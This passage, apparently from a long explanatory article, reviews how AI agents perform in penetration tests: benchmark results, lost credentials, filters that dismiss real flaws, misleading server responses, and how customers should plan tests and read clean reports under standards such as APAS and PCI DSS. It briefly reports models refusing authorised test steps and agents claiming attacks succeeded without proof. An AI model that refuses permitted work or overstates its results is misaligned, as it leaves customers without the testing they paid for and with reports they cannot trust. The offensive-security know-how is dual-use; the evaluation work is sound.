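GPT-4o is an old model, so the 31% is out of date, but the table is still useful because it shows where the losses occurred. An incomplete list of weaknesses accounted for 19 points and poor choices about the next step for 14. A third of the chains failed even when the list and the next step were correct, so GPT-4o also had trouble writing working attacks.

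The researchers scored nine models on how well their choices matched the experts' priorities, with 1 for perfect agreement. The average was 0.25, about the same as the 0.245 from sorting the weaknesses by CVSS score. In one log, GPT-4o judged each weakness separately and overlooked that an attacker had to get past a login before another weakness became usable. An agent that made the same mistake would miss the chain in the theatre's office, where the backup account's excessive permissions look harmless until somebody has its password.

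Singer and colleagues built Incalmo, a system that takes much of this work away from the model. The model chooses among a few broad tasks, such as scanning a network, moving to another machine or copying data out. Ordinary programs carry out the tasks, record every machine and password, and work out which machines the agent can now reach. With Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 4 captured a critical asset in 37 of 40 practice networks, each with 22 to 50 machines. When the same model instead had a command line and a prompt written with an expert's help, it succeeded in 3 of the 40.

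Irrelevant tasks, mistakes and cluttered output may explain why the models did so badly with the command line. In the logs, 47% to 90% of the tasks had nothing to do with the goal, depending on the model and the network, and another 6% to 41% were relevant but carried out incorrectly. Useful facts were also hard to find in the output. In one run, a single command returned more than 30,000 characters of file paths.

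Incalmo's score of 37 out of 40 counts the networks where it captured at least one critical asset, so it may have missed others. The network modelled on the Equifax breach, for example, had 48 databases to copy. The chains used only known kinds of weakness, and nobody was defending the networks. The advantage of a special harness may shrink as models improve. In tests by Deng and colleagues, five systems scored between 27% and 39% on the web challenges with GPT-4o, and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5.

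Markovic (2026), in *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*, describes a review by five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, of 111 studies from 2025 and 2026. They concluded that agents handle separate stages well but lose track of machines, passwords, sessions and routes when moving from one stage to the next. They attributed most failed moves between machines to an outdated picture of the network. They also found that agents accept plausible output as proof of success, and recommended that the model that performs an action should not also judge whether it worked. The review draws on both PentestEval and Incalmo, so it doesn't independently confirm either, but it shows that similar failures recur across many systems.

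### Finding the flaw but not finishing

In the studies so far, a failed run could mean that the agent never found the right flaw or that it found the flaw but could not exploit it. Tarun Koyalwar, a researcher at the security company ProjectDiscovery, read failed runs by hand to separate the two. The agents had attacked practice websites without source code or hints. He reports in *Watching Agents Work* that only one of 54 failures came from not finding the flaw. In 46, the agent attacked the right flaw but could not finish. He doesn't say what happened in the other seven.

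Some agents came very close to succeeding but failed. One named the right flaw and technique three times in forty turns and did something else each time. Another worked out the entire chain but failed because it left one character unencoded. A third read the correct machine name in a settings file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong machine.

Koyalwar concludes that the agents mainly struggled to act on what they knew, and that more training in method would not have made these runs succeed. That seems right for these targets. The agents often guessed the type of flaw as soon as they saw a page, which was cheaper and faster than searching systematically. Some might have finished with more turns or another attempt, so the failure may be partly due to a limited budget. Koyalwar tried two ways of separating lack of ability from lack of opportunity, and the results differed by a factor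 of about five.

However, the audit is weak evidence about how well agents search, because each website had a planted flaw. Searching a small site is much easier for an agent that knows it contains a flaw than searching a company's whole network, where most pages and machines are of no use to an attacker. In ARTEMIS's hint trials on the university network, the agent often missed a flaw even when it knew which machine to attack. On AnonVul's disguised applications, agents failed most often because they didn't work out the rule that the application should enforce. An agent can therefore be good at finding planted flaws and still miss the start of a real chain.

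### Reading the log of an unfinished chain

A run that stopped halfway through a chain may produce the same clean report as a run on a secure system. A customer can use the log to tell the two apart, and can check it for three problems without repeating the test.

**Lost credentials.** The reader lists every password, key and login session the agent found, with the time and the machine, then searches the rest of the log for each one. It is a bad sign if the agent guesses passwords for an account whose password it already has, or tries a password on the wrong machine. If the agent never used a credential, the tester should be able to explain why, for example because the account was out of scope. The review recommends recording where each credential came from, who owns it, where the agent may try it and when it expires. With that record, much of this check could be automated.

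To detect **premature commitment**, the reader looks for long series of attempts that produce nothing new. A useful rule from Lovelace and colleagues is that changing only a username, path, word list or command option does not count as a new approach. By that rule, 47 attempts to crack one password with different lists are one approach. The reader should then check what other leads the agent had at the time. Counting tasks by type reveals the opposite pattern, in which the agent keeps exploring and never attacks. Fifty scans and tests without one serious attempt at an attack would be a reason to ask for another run.

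**Abandoned leads.** The reader lists every flaw the agent suspected and everything it noted to return to later, then looks for an action that tested each one. A lead may have gone untested because the agent forgot it or because the harness dropped it automatically, as PentestGPT v2 did with the game protocol. The tester can give the untested leads to a person or a fresh agent, starting with those that could give access to other machines or accounts.

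An agent's stated reasoning may omit some of what it considered. The closed models in Koyalwar's audit provided only a summary of their reasoning, which left out most of the details needed to explain a failure. A customer should therefore ask for every command and its full response, which show whether the agent tried a lead even if the summary doesn't mention it.

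## Filtering false alarms without losing real findings

Most harnesses check an agent's findings before reporting them, because many are false alarms and somebody has to read whatever gets through. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that curl closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. But a check can also reject real vulnerabilities, even ones the agent has fully investigated. In the theatre's test, it discarded the only critical one, the password reset flaw.

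### Real flaws among the rejected alerts

Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Sifting the Noise*, measured both effects. They gave agents alerts from scanners that read source code and asked whether each alert was real. Their main test used an OWASP benchmark of 2,740 small Java programs, 1,415 with a vulnerability and 1,325 without. Between them, four scanners had flagged 98.3% of the safe programs. The best setup, Claude Sonnet 4 in a harness called SWE-agent, cut that to 6.3%.

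The researchers then ran the same setup on the vulnerable programs. In 1,411 completed runs, the setup dismissed 314 real vulnerabilities, or 22.25%. The miss rate depended heavily on the type of weakness.

| Weakness | Real cases dismissed |
|---|---|
| A page runs code that a user supplied | 0.41% |
| The database runs a user's text as commands | 1.10% |
| The operating system runs a user's text as commands | 2.38% |
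| A cookie lacks a protective setting | 50.00% |
| The program mixes trusted and untrusted data | 77.11% |
| Weak encryption | 77.17% |
| Weak hashing (a way of scrambling data such as passwords) | 84.50% |

The last four rows account for about 289 of the 314 dismissals. For the first three rows, the agent can trace a user's input through the code to the place where it does damage. The others have no such path to trace, so the agent has to know, for example, that an algorithm is outdated or which data the program should trust. It sometimes dismissed these alerts as advice on good practice, or assumed protections that did not exist. The benchmark has no business-logic flaws, but they also lack a path to trace, so a filter may well handle them just as badly.

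The loss could be smaller when weighted by severity, because the filter kept nearly all the flaws that let a user run commands, and those are often severe. But it could be larger for a company whose weak hashing would expose every customer's password after a break-in.

Results were very different on other code. On 50 alerts from recent C and C++ projects, the same setup rejected 21 of 22 false alarms and kept 27 of 28 real flaws. On alerts from real Java projects, GPT-5 in another harness, OpenHands, rejected 28 of 30 false alarms but also 12 of 18 real flaws. This setup produced the study's headline figure for real Java code, 93.3% of false alarms identified. DeepSeek Chat in OpenHands kept all 19 real flaws but rejected only 12 of 31 false alarms.

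Newer models also reject real findings. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026), models searched one company's production code and then reviewed their own reports in a separate session. Over two runs each, 12 models rejected 1,232 reports. Later review found that 680 of these described real defects, though many duplicated a report the model had kept. Counting each defect once per run, the models kept 3,979 and lost 455, or about 10%. These totals include ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities.

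GPT-5.6 Sol kept 98.2% of its real findings in this review, while one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro kept only 77.4%. For both models, about 6% of the vulnerabilities that survived the review were false or unproven, so a customer who saw only the final reports could not have told which model had discarded more than a fifth of its real findings.

### What a filter does to 200 candidates

Suppose a system has 25 real vulnerabilities and an agent flags 200 candidates, of which 20 are real. Precision is 20/200, or 10%, and recall is 20/25, or 80%. A filter then removes 90% of the 180 false candidates, leaving 18, and keeps 77.7% of the 20 real ones, or 15.5 on average.

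precision = 15.5 / (15.5 + 18) = 46%

recall = 15.5 / 25 = 62%

The customer now has about 34 findings to read instead of 200, and nearly half are real, but recall has fallen by 18 points. A filter can only remove candidates, so it can never raise recall.

How the filter affects the test's value depends on which real findings it dismisses. Suppose 5 of the 25 vulnerabilities are critical and 20 are medium, and the agent's 20 real candidates consist of 4 critical and 16 medium ones. The table weights each critical vulnerability at 1,000 and each medium one at 10.

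| | Precision | Recall | Severity-weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Filter dismisses only medium findings | 46% | 62% | 79% |
| Filter dismisses both grades at the same rate | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| Filter dismisses the critical findings first | 46% | 62% | 3% |

The last three rows have identical precision and recall, but in the last one the test has lost almost all its value. Even if a critical flaw counts as only five medium ones, as in GitHub's bounties, severity-weighted recall in that row would be 35%. A vendor that advertises a low false alarm rate should therefore also run its filter on known severe flaws and publish how many the filter keeps.

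### When a server's response misleads

Many checking errors come from misreading an ordinary web response. A server usually sends the status code 200 when it handles a request without an error, but this doesn't mean that an attack worked. ARTEMIS reported successful logins after seeing this code, when the site had only sent it back to the login page, and an agent in the AnonVul tests mistook a success code for a break-in. Agents can also make the opposite error and treat a refusal as proof of safety, when their session may have expired or their request may have contained a mistake.

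*ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents confirm vulnerabilities when the evidence misleads them. Five models attacked a practice web shop through a program that could alter the shop's responses, so an attack could work without the agent seeing the real result. The researchers paired each altered run with one in which the same model saw the real responses, giving 225 pairs. They counted a vulnerability as confirmed only if the agent obtained the evidence, reported the flaw as verified, and had a log that supported the claim.

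| Vulnerability | What the agent saw instead | Confirmed with real responses | Confirmed with altered responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login and search pages pass typed text to the database | A failed login or an empty search result, every time | 44.0% | 0% |
| Login token contains a scrambled password | A first token without the password; later ones unaltered | 84.0% | 58.7% |
| One customer can open another's basket | Apparently their own basket, empty, on the first two tries | 45.3% | 40.0% |

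The drop for the basket is only four runs out of 75, which could easily be chance. The database result is much clearer. Agents typically took 14 more actions than in the paired run, and many of these were repeats. In 19 of the 75 altered runs, they tried a different approach. None recovered the proof, even though the researchers had left a route to it open. Doubling the time limit in a separate trial didn't help either.

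The 0% comes from a stress test, since few websites disguise successful attacks so consistently. The figures for real responses are more worrying for an ordinary customer, because agents confirmed two of the three vulnerabilities less than half the time even when nothing misled them.

In one run, Qwen3.7-Max claimed to have opened another customer's basket, then reread the response and found that the basket appeared to be its own. It requested a third customer's basket and got real proof. In another run, after a long series of empty search results, the same model mistakenly reported an ordinary wildcard search as a confirmed database flaw.

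Comparison requests can catch both kinds of error. To test the theatre's receipts, an agent can use the second customer's account to request three receipts: that customer's own, the first customer's, and one that doesn't exist. If the request for the nonexistent receipt also returns a success code, the agent can't rely on the code and has to compare the contents of the pages. If the customer's own receipt fails to open, something is wrong with the test, so a refusal to show the first customer's receipt isn't evidence that the site is secure.

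### Who should check

The cheapest way to check a finding is to have the same model review it, but the model may repeat its original mistake. Adding more copies of the model doesn't necessarily help. Agarwal used more than 80 agents to look for flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Ten dedicated reviewers unanimously confirmed a flaw that did not exist, and a single test with three cases disproved it. Reviewers also unanimously rejected a real flaw in an image-colour library because triggering it seemed to need a 174 MB file. Another agent, told to look for a way to make the attack practical, reduced the file to 4.8 KB, and the flaw received a CVE.

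A model from a different company may catch mistakes that the first model misses. In one of Agarwal's projects, such a model found mistakes in 3 of 19 repairs that the first model family had approved. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because one person ran the whole campaign and did not test the parts of the method separately.

A program can check attacks that have a clear signal of success, but it must verify that the signal came from the target. One of Agarwal's demonstrations appeared to confirm a leak but was measuring its own output. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Automated Exploit Generation with Constraint-Guided Comprehension and Reflection* (2026) describes a checker that rejects any demonstration that runs a test command itself instead of making the vulnerable software run it.

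Programs can also discard findings for trivial reasons. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (Evron, 2026) examines 12 open-source harnesses that look for flaws in code. Three require the model's verdict in a fixed format and treat any other reply as "no vulnerability". One accepts a finding only if the reply begins with "TRUE", so "This is TRUE" would count as a rejection. Another harness, raptor, can drop a finding the model rated as confident if no other tool supports it, yet report one rated only as suspicious.

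People can weigh evidence that no automated test covers, but they are slow and can disagree. Two experienced programmers who separately labelled Xiong and Zhang's 50 C and C++ alerts gave different answers on seven. It makes sense for programs to test candidates that have a clear signal, for a different model to look for errors in the rest, and for people to review only severe or disputed candidates.

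### What counts as proof

Galea Curmi and Wilde grade findings on a six-level scale:

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| T0 | A model has reported the flaw |
| T1 | The same model still accepts it after rereading the code |
| T2 | A different model has reviewed it and not refuted it |
| T3 | A demonstration works on a local copy of the software |
| T4 | The demonstration works on the vulnerable version and fails on the repaired one |
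| T5 | The software's maintainers have confirmed it, or it has a CVE |

The first three levels rest on models' opinions, which can be wrong even when unanimous, as the false OpenSSL finding shows. Galea Curmi and Wilde require a working demonstration before they report a flaw to maintainers. On a live website, the equivalent of T3 is to repeat the attack in a fresh session and see the same harmful effect. A retest can provide T4 once the owner has repaired the flaw.

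However, requiring a demonstration for every finding would exclude some real vulnerabilities. A tester may not be allowed to crash a hospital's server or take over a real customer's account, so some of the most harmful flaws are also the hardest to prove safely. It is better to list the level of proof next to each finding's severity. A critical finding at T2 deserves attention even though it isn't yet confirmed.

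### Keeping a list of unconfirmed leads

A candidate finding that a test has disproved can be discarded, but one that nobody could prove or disprove should go on a separate list of unconfirmed leads. *VulnSAGE* (2026) describes an alert checker that can return "uncertain" as a verdict, and ATOBench's agents are instructed to keep verified, suspected and rejected findings apart. The main report can then have high precision, and readers can still see the unconfirmed leads.

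One objection to the second list is that it brings back the false alarms. In the example with 200 candidates, the filter dismissed 162 false ones and about 4.5 real ones. If all of them became leads, only 2.7% would be real. In one of Xiong and Zhang's labelling exercises, judging 48 alerts took about 20 hours, or 25 minutes each. At that speed, someone would need 69 hours to check every lead.

Ranking the leads by possible harm makes the job manageable. An average US penetration tester earns $60 an hour, so 25 minutes of their time costs $25. The table multiplies the 2.7% chance by the expected losses estimated earlier for a mid-sized company.

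| Severity if the lead is real | Expected loss | Average loss avoided per lead checked |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | $30,000 | $800 |
| High | $4,000 | $107 |
| Medium | $400 | $11 |
| Low | $30 | $0.80 |

Excluding the cost of repairs, only critical and high leads are worth checking. This remains true at a consultant's rate of $200 an hour, when each check costs $83. If 30 of the leads are critical or high, checking only those takes 12.5 hours instead of the 69 needed to check every lead.

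The ranking depends on accurate estimates of harm. Galea Curmi and Wilde note that models typically overstate severity. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) tested eight models on 240 bug bounty reports and found that the models' severity errors followed a pattern. Such errors can push the wrong reports to the front of a queue. A person who knows the business should therefore rank the leads by what an attacker would gain, not by how alarming the model's description sounds. Even if only one in five "critical" leads would really be critical and the rest medium, checking one would still avoid about $170 in losses on average.

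Vendors could abuse the list of leads by putting every vague suspicion on it and later claiming to have warned the customer. To prevent this, the customer can score the two lists separately and record how many leads prove real. Rejections should not be permanent. Evron found that a harness called deepsec matches new findings with old ones by type and title. If someone marked the old finding as a false alarm, the new one stays out of the report, even if the flaw is now real.

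Each lead needs a short note on the suspected harm, the evidence so far, and what would confirm it or rule it out. For the theatre's password reset, the note might read, "The reset appeared to give access to another customer's account. The agent could not confirm this without a mailbox. The flaw could be critical." The theatre could set up a mailbox in a few minutes and have a fresh agent try the reset again.

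## Planning a test and reading a clean report

Suppose the theatre has fixed the flaws listed in its first report and wants a second test before its busiest season. It must make five decisions, each of which limits the next: which outcomes would hurt it most, what the tester may touch and know, which work goes to agents and which to people, how many runs to buy, and what the report must show. These decisions also determine how much the theatre can conclude from a clean report, one that lists no serious findings.

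### Worst outcomes, scope and access

Europe's largest banks already plan tests around the harm an attack could do. Under the European Commission's regulation on threat-led testing, a bank chooses which of its critical functions to test, and its management body approves the scope. An outside intelligence firm then proposes attacks on those functions, and the bank selects at least three. A theatre can do a smaller version of this by listing its three worst outcomes on one sheet of paper. For example, someone might copy the customer database, take over accounts and spend the gift vouchers in them, or collect refunds the theatre doesn't owe.

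Each outcome determines part of the scope. A proper test of refunds checks whether money leaves the theatre's account, which may involve the payment company's servers. If the payment company refuses permission, the theatre should record before the test that it can only partly test that outcome.

The next choice is how much to tell the tester. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (2026), a new industry standard for judging the results of automated tests, treats black-box, grey-box and white-box testing as answers to different questions and ranks none above the others in general. But a vendor that makes one of the standard's strongest claims without using source code must explain why it didn't use the code and what the test may have missed as a result.

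Handing over the source code creates a risk that it will leak. *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), a statement by the EU's three financial supervisory authorities (ESAs), advises firms to keep source code confidential because AI models can search leaked code for flaws. Before sharing the code, a customer should therefore ask where it will be stored, who can read it and when the vendor will delete it. For most websites, I expect better coverage to be worth this risk, but a bank may decide otherwise.

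The theatre should also decide in advance when to help the agent. The EU regulation requires testers to plan their "leg-ups" before the attack begins. The theatre could agree to supply a working session if the agent hasn't logged in after an hour. Otherwise the agent might spend most of its budget on the login page.

### Dividing the work between agents and people

There are three main ways to combine agents and people. Agents can test first and a person can cover the rest, a person can direct the agents throughout, or the two can test separately and compare results. The table shows the cost of each, based on three ten-hour agent runs at $59 an hour, the cost of the stronger ARTEMIS agent, and a consultant at $200 an hour. The number of consultant hours is assumed.

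| Arrangement | Consultant's hours | Total cost | Misses likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents first, then a person on the remainder | 20 | $5,770 | Flaws in areas that the agents wrongly marked as tested |
| A person directs the agents | 30 | $7,770 | Flaws that neither the person nor the agents think to look for |
| Separate tests, compared afterwards | 40 | $9,770 | Flaws that are hard for both |

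The consultant accounts for at least 69% of the cost in every row, so the customer should plan the consultant's hours most carefully. Agents can be cheaper still when they have source code. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* gives an average cost of about $152 per task for a 2025 contest in which seven automated systems found 54 vulnerabilities in 54 million lines of code.

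Kaplan (2026), in *Agentic AI Pen Testing*, argues that agents should go first, mapping the system, checking for known weaknesses and sorting duplicates, while people confirm the findings, link them into chains and look for business-logic flaws. The article gives no measurements, and Kaplan runs Synack, which sells this arrangement. Parts of this division of labor also look dated. Since the article appeared in January 2026, agents have linked several Linux kernel flaws without help, and agents with source code have found most of the access-control flaws in one collection.

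A more serious problem is that people who work only from the agents' leads can miss vulnerabilities that left none. The theatre's first test missed four vulnerabilities. The password reset and the upload form had left evidence in the log, but the hidden staff page and the double refund had left no lead, so a consultant who followed up every lead could have found at most two of the four. The consultant should therefore also get the list of worst outcomes, the table of forbidden actions and a list of everything the agents did not test.

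The best figures on agents directed by a person come from AutoPenBench, a 2024 benchmark with 33 tasks. *How Agentic Pentesting Separates Test Failures From Real Security Findings* (Jha, 2026) reports that an agent alone solved 21% of the tasks (7), and an agent working with a person solved 64% (21). The gap was widest on tasks based on real vulnerabilities, where the agent alone tended to lose track of what it was doing.

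A customer is unlikely to gain as much today because newer agents need much less help to carry out an attack, as the RAND challenges showed. Direction probably still helps when an agent has to choose among thousands of machines or doesn't know the application's rules, though ARTEMIS's hint trials are weak evidence for this.

The university study offers some indirect evidence for separate tests. ARTEMIS and the professionals missed different vulnerabilities, so a combined report would have included more of them than either report alone. Separate tests also let the customer estimate how many flaws both sides missed, which the other two arrangements don't allow.

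Nobody appears to have compared all three arrangements on the same target at the same cost. In one survey, 47% of organisations said they preferred a mix of people and software, but that doesn't show the mix finds more. For a small site like the theatre's, I'd run the agents first and have the consultant test the areas they didn't cover. A bank that tests every year could occasionally pay for separate tests to find out what its usual arrangement misses.

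The contract should describe precisely whatever the customer chooses. APAS has four classes of autonomy, ranging from people leading the test with an agent's help to agents working alone until someone reviews the result. It forbids vendors from treating greater autonomy as evidence of a better test.

### What another run adds

Agents vary from run to run, so a second run usually finds something the first one missed. If flaw i has a chance p_i of turning up in any one run, then after k independent runs

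expected number found = sum of (1 − (1 − p_i)^k)

Suppose a system has 20 flaws. In each run, an agent has a 60% chance of finding each of ten flaws, 20% for each of another five, and 1% for each of the last five.

| Runs | Found of the ten at 60% | Found of the five at 20% | Found of the five at 1% | Total | Forecast from the average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 7.05 | 7.05 |
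| 3 | 9.4 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 11.9 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 13.5 | 17.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 14.9 | 19.7 |
| 50 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 17.0 | 20.0 |

The last column assumes that every flaw has the same chance of being found. One run finds 7.05 of the 20 flaws, or about 35%. If each flaw had that chance in every run, five runs would find 89% of them, or 17.7. The agent actually finds 13.5, because later runs mostly find the same easy flaws again and add few hard ones. A flaw with a 1% chance per run takes 69 runs before the agent is more likely than not to have found it. Ethibench's merged runs of Strix with Sonnet fit this pattern.

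At $590 a run, the second run costs about $180 for each new flaw it finds, the fourth $625 and the tenth $3,250. The mid-sized company in the earlier example expected to lose $400 from a typical medium-severity flaw and $4,000 from a high-severity one. From the fourth run on, the company would pay more to find each new flaw than it expects to lose from a medium one, so another run makes sense only if it has a fair chance of finding something more serious.

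The customer doesn't know the chances in advance but can count the findings that appeared in only one run. Dividing that count by the number of runs gives a rough and slightly high estimate of how many new flaws the next run would find. In this example, there would be about three such findings after five runs, so the estimate is 0.6, while the true figure is 0.44. A low result means the agent has little left that it can easily find, but the system may still have many flaws. Here, six or seven of the 20 are still unfound.

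At this point it's better to change the test than to repeat it. Five more runs would find another 1.4 flaws on average. A single different test with a 30% chance of finding each of the hardest flaws would find as many among those alone.

**Changing what the agent can access** is often the cheapest option. On AnonVul, source code helped every system, while extra time and money added little on the hardest flaws. A flaw can also be impossible to find in any run if the agent lacks the necessary account or nobody has written down the refund rule.

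**Changing the model** costs little more than another run, but different models share many blind spots, as the overlap between systems on AnonVul suggests.

**Changing the tester** from an agent to a person costs the most. It makes most sense when the log shows that the agent reached the right pages but didn't understand which actions should be forbidden there, and nobody can write those rules down for it.

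The customer and vendor should agree on the number of runs before testing starts. Otherwise the vendor could stop after a run that found little, or show only the best run. APAS requires vendors that make its stronger claims to fix the run count and the method of combining runs in advance, and to hand over the results of each run. It also forbids them to treat a flaw as absent because a later run didn't find it again. If one run out of five finds a real critical flaw, the report must include that flaw and not just an average across the runs.

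The site should also stay the same between runs. If the theatre installs a new checkout page after the second run, nobody can tell whether a different result in the third run came from the agent or the new page. APAS doesn't require the customer to restore the site each time, but the vendor must disclose whether the site was restored.

### What a clean report proves

Suppose that 30 of every 100 sites like the theatre's have a critical flaw, and that a tester finds such a flaw 60% of the time. The tester will find it on 18 sites and miss it on 12. With the 70 sites that have no critical flaw, that makes 82 reports without a critical finding, and 12 of them, or 15%, will be wrong. If a second tester finds such flaws only 20% of the time, 24 of its 94 reports without a critical finding, or 26%, will be wrong. A clean report from the second tester therefore lowers the theatre's chance of having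 a critical flaw only from 30% to 26%.

In general, if r is the chance of a critical flaw beforehand and d is the chance that the tester would find it,

chance of a critical flaw after a clean report = r(1 − d) / (r(1 − d) + 1 − r)

This assumes that someone has checked the findings, so that a site without a critical flaw doesn't receive a false alarm.

| Chance beforehand | Tester finds it 20% of the time | 40% | 60% | 90% |
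|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| 30% | 26% | 20% | 15% | 4% |
| 60% | 55% | 47% | 38% | 13% |

The first three detection rates are close to the best agents' results on AnonVul without source code, in OpenAI's web tests and on Ethibench. None of those results is specific to critical flaws, so they are only a starting point. The chance assumed before the test is also a judgement. It should be higher for a site that nobody has tested, or that has just changed its login system, than for one that has passed several good tests.

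A customer can get a better estimate of the detection rate by putting flaws it has already repaired back into a private copy of the site. These should include the kinds of flaws it fears most. A few planted flaws give only a rough estimate. If the agent finds four out of five, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%.

Repeated clean runs are weaker evidence than they seem if there are flaws the agent can never find. With a 20% detection rate and five independent runs, the formula lowers the chance of a critical flaw from 30% to 12%. Suppose instead that half of all critical flaws each have a 40% chance of being found in each run, and the agent can never find the other half. The average detection rate is still 20%, but five clean runs lower the chance only to 19%, and more runs can't bring it below about 18%. A clean report from a different kind of tester would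 be much stronger evidence than another clean run from the same agent.

If the expected loss from a critical flaw is $30,000 and the owner repairs what the tester finds, the 60% tester prevents an average loss of $5,400 (30% × 60% × $30,000), and the 20% tester prevents $1,800. Counting only critical flaws, the company could therefore pay up to $3,600 more for the better tester.

An entirely empty report is more suspicious than a clean one. PCI SSC's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024), the card council's main set of rules, advises that a test which found nothing usually points to shortcomings in the tester. For example, if 99% of systems have at least one flaw, and a good tester finds something on 95% of those, about 83% of the tester's empty reports come from systems with flaws.

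### What the report must disclose

A detection rate applies only to the parts of the system that the agent tested. Suppose half of the theatre's possible critical flaws lie behind the login, and the agent lost its session before testing there. A 60% detection rate then becomes 30% overall, and the chance of a critical flaw after a clean report rises from 15% to 23%. The theatre can make this correction only if the report records the lost session.

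Jha, who works for the testing vendor Strobes, describes how a report can hide an expired login. The site refuses a request, and the agent carries on as an anonymous visitor while the software marks the private pages as tested. Logging back in isn't always enough, because if the agent does so as an administrator, every later test of what an ordinary customer is allowed to see is worthless.

To avoid such mistakes, Jha separates six reasons for a failed action: an unavailable site, an expired login, a crashed tool, a mistake by the agent, a defence that blocked the request, or inconclusive evidence. Sending an ordinary request alongside the attack helps tell these apart. If both fail, the site is probably down. If only the attack fails, repeatedly and with a valid login, a defence probably stopped it, though a different version of the attack might still work. The agent should call something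 "not vulnerable" only if it completed the test and the harm did not occur.

An agent also has to be careful about repeating actions that change something. If a refund request times out, the refund may still have gone through. Sending the request again could cost the theatre money and muddle the results of the test for double refunds, so the agent should check the payment record first.

The theatre could ask for the following:

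| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| Areas reached, and how thoroughly | The agent opened every account page but never completed a group booking |
| Accounts used | Two customers and one box-office worker; no manager |
| Lost sessions | The box-office login expired at 2:10; the agent noticed at 3:40 and repeated the tests in between |
| Refused or unfinished tasks | The model refused one test of the password reset, and time ran out before the upload form |
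| Leads dropped | Voucher codes looked easy to guess, but the agent had no unused voucher to test |
| Changes during the test | The theatre updated its checkout page on the second day |

Refusals, like GPT-6 Astra's blocked attempts on AnonVul, are not evidence that the site is secure, so they need their own entry. Dropped leads belong on the list of unconfirmed leads.

A coverage percentage is easy to inflate. Suppose the theatre's site has 120 pages, and an agent discovers 80 and tests 76. It can report 95% coverage even though it has tested only 63% of the site. APAS therefore requires vendors that make its strongest claims to compare the agent's discoveries with a separate list. The weakest kind of list comes from the owner, who may have forgotten an old staff page, and it isn't enough for those claims. A stronger one comes from an evaluator who directs a search beyond what the agent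 found, and the strongest comes from an independent discovery tool.

Even an accurate page count gives little indication of how thoroughly the agent tested each page. The agent may have opened a page once without testing it as several users or completing a booking. Under APAS, vendors should describe which of these the agent did in each area, and state if it never tried to open one user's data from another's account. The alliance hasn't yet published its definitions of a unit of coverage, so a vendor that follows the standard must describe depth in words and may not give a percentage.

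APAS also requires a separate statement when there are no confirmed findings, or when a strong claim rests on only minor ones. The statement must list the roles and workflows tested, the exclusions, the areas left untested and the conditions that limited the test. This is a good requirement to copy into a contract.

The APAS rule for confirming an access flaw needs correcting before anyone copies it. It requires the vendor to show that a request succeeds for a user without permission and fails for a user with permission. The theatre's receipt flaw could never meet this condition, because a receipt's rightful owner can open it too. The drafters probably meant that the vendor should also show the site refusing a comparison request, as evidence that the data is private.

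APAS has four lead authors, all of whom work for Terra Security, which sells AI penetration tests. The requirements could still be sound, and several would be inconvenient for vendors. No product can hold an APAS certificate yet, because the alliance hasn't published the documents that evaluators need.

### What the rules say about automated testing

PCI DSS requires regular penetration tests from both inside and outside the network. A qualified employee or outside company must carry them out, and must be organisationally independent of the system's owners. The standard calls penetration testing "a highly manual process" in which the tester may use some automated tools. Its section on penetration testing doesn't mention or ban AI agents. It seems to allow a qualified tester to use agents and take responsibility for the results, but it probably doesn't allow an agent's report that no qualified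 person has examined.

The card council's separate guidance on AI is for the assessors who check whether businesses comply. PCI SSC's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments Guidelines* (2025) allows assessors to use AI to review documents and draft reports, and leaves the final decisions to people. This is not permission for automated penetration tests, although it suggests how the council thinks about AI. The US standards agency NIST published SP 800-115, its general guide to security testing, in 2008, long before language-model agents existed.

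The EU's rules for threat-led tests are more specific about people. An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. An agent can't fill any of these roles, but the rules on testers don't stop a qualified team from using one. After the attack, the testers and the bank's defenders have to work together on the weaknesses found and, where relevant, on anything the testers couldn't test. Any customer could sensibly deal with the gaps in a report the same way.

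European supervisors now encourage more automation, within limits. The ESAs warn that annual penetration tests may be too infrequent when attackers use AI, and recommend testing more often. They suggest that AI can strengthen teams that imitate attackers "in addition to existing technical and staff capabilities". Their examples add no new legal requirements. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, a letter to bank chief executives, the European Central Bank's chief supervisor accepts AI tools as a complement to vulnerability scanning if banks assess the risks first and keep people in charge (Buch, 2026). Buch doesn't say whether an agent can replace a penetration test.

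CREST, an industry body that accredits security companies, went further in July by announcing an accreditation for companies that use AI in penetration tests (Simpson, 2026). The announcement reported that 69% of testing providers already did so. It also reported that 85% of providers expect clients to demand more openness about AI, which is more useful for buyers to know. In earlier research, CREST found that providers used AI mainly for reconnaissance, analysis and reporting, and still relied on people for the riskier stages.

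The accreditation is optional, but Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that CREST can enforce it through its complaints process. Ten companies were the first to receive it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. The accreditation is evidence that a company supervises its AI responsibly, not that its agents find severe flaws. CREST has also announced requirements for AI in threat-led tests but had not published them when the first accreditation opened.

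OWASP's draft standard, APTS, has 173 requirements, most of them about keeping an agent within its scope, under control and accountable. Only 15 concern reporting. A vendor could meet every safety requirement in APTS and still miss most critical flaws. APAS focuses on whether a customer can rely on the results, so the two standards can complement each other.

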